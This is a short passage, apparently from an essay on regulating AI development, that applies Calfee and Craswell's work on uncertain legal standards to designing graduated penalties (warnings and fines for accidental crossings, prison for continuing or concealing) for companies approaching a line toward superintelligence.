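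Calfee and Craswell's analysis also suggests changing the penalty itself. If the penalty is small for a slight violation and rises with the harm, people no longer have a reason to stay far from the line. They may instead take a little too much risk, because they might still escape punishment. Calfee and Craswell derive a starting penalty that balances these effects exactly, but a legislature could calculate it only if it knew how the chance of punishment changes near the line, which nobody knows for AI.

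A regulator could give a warning or a modest fine to people who cross the line by mistake, and reserve long prison sentences for those who continue after a warning or hide what they are doing. This would reassure evaluators a good deal. A company determined to build a superintelligence would gain little, because it would have to stop at the first warning or face the full sentence.
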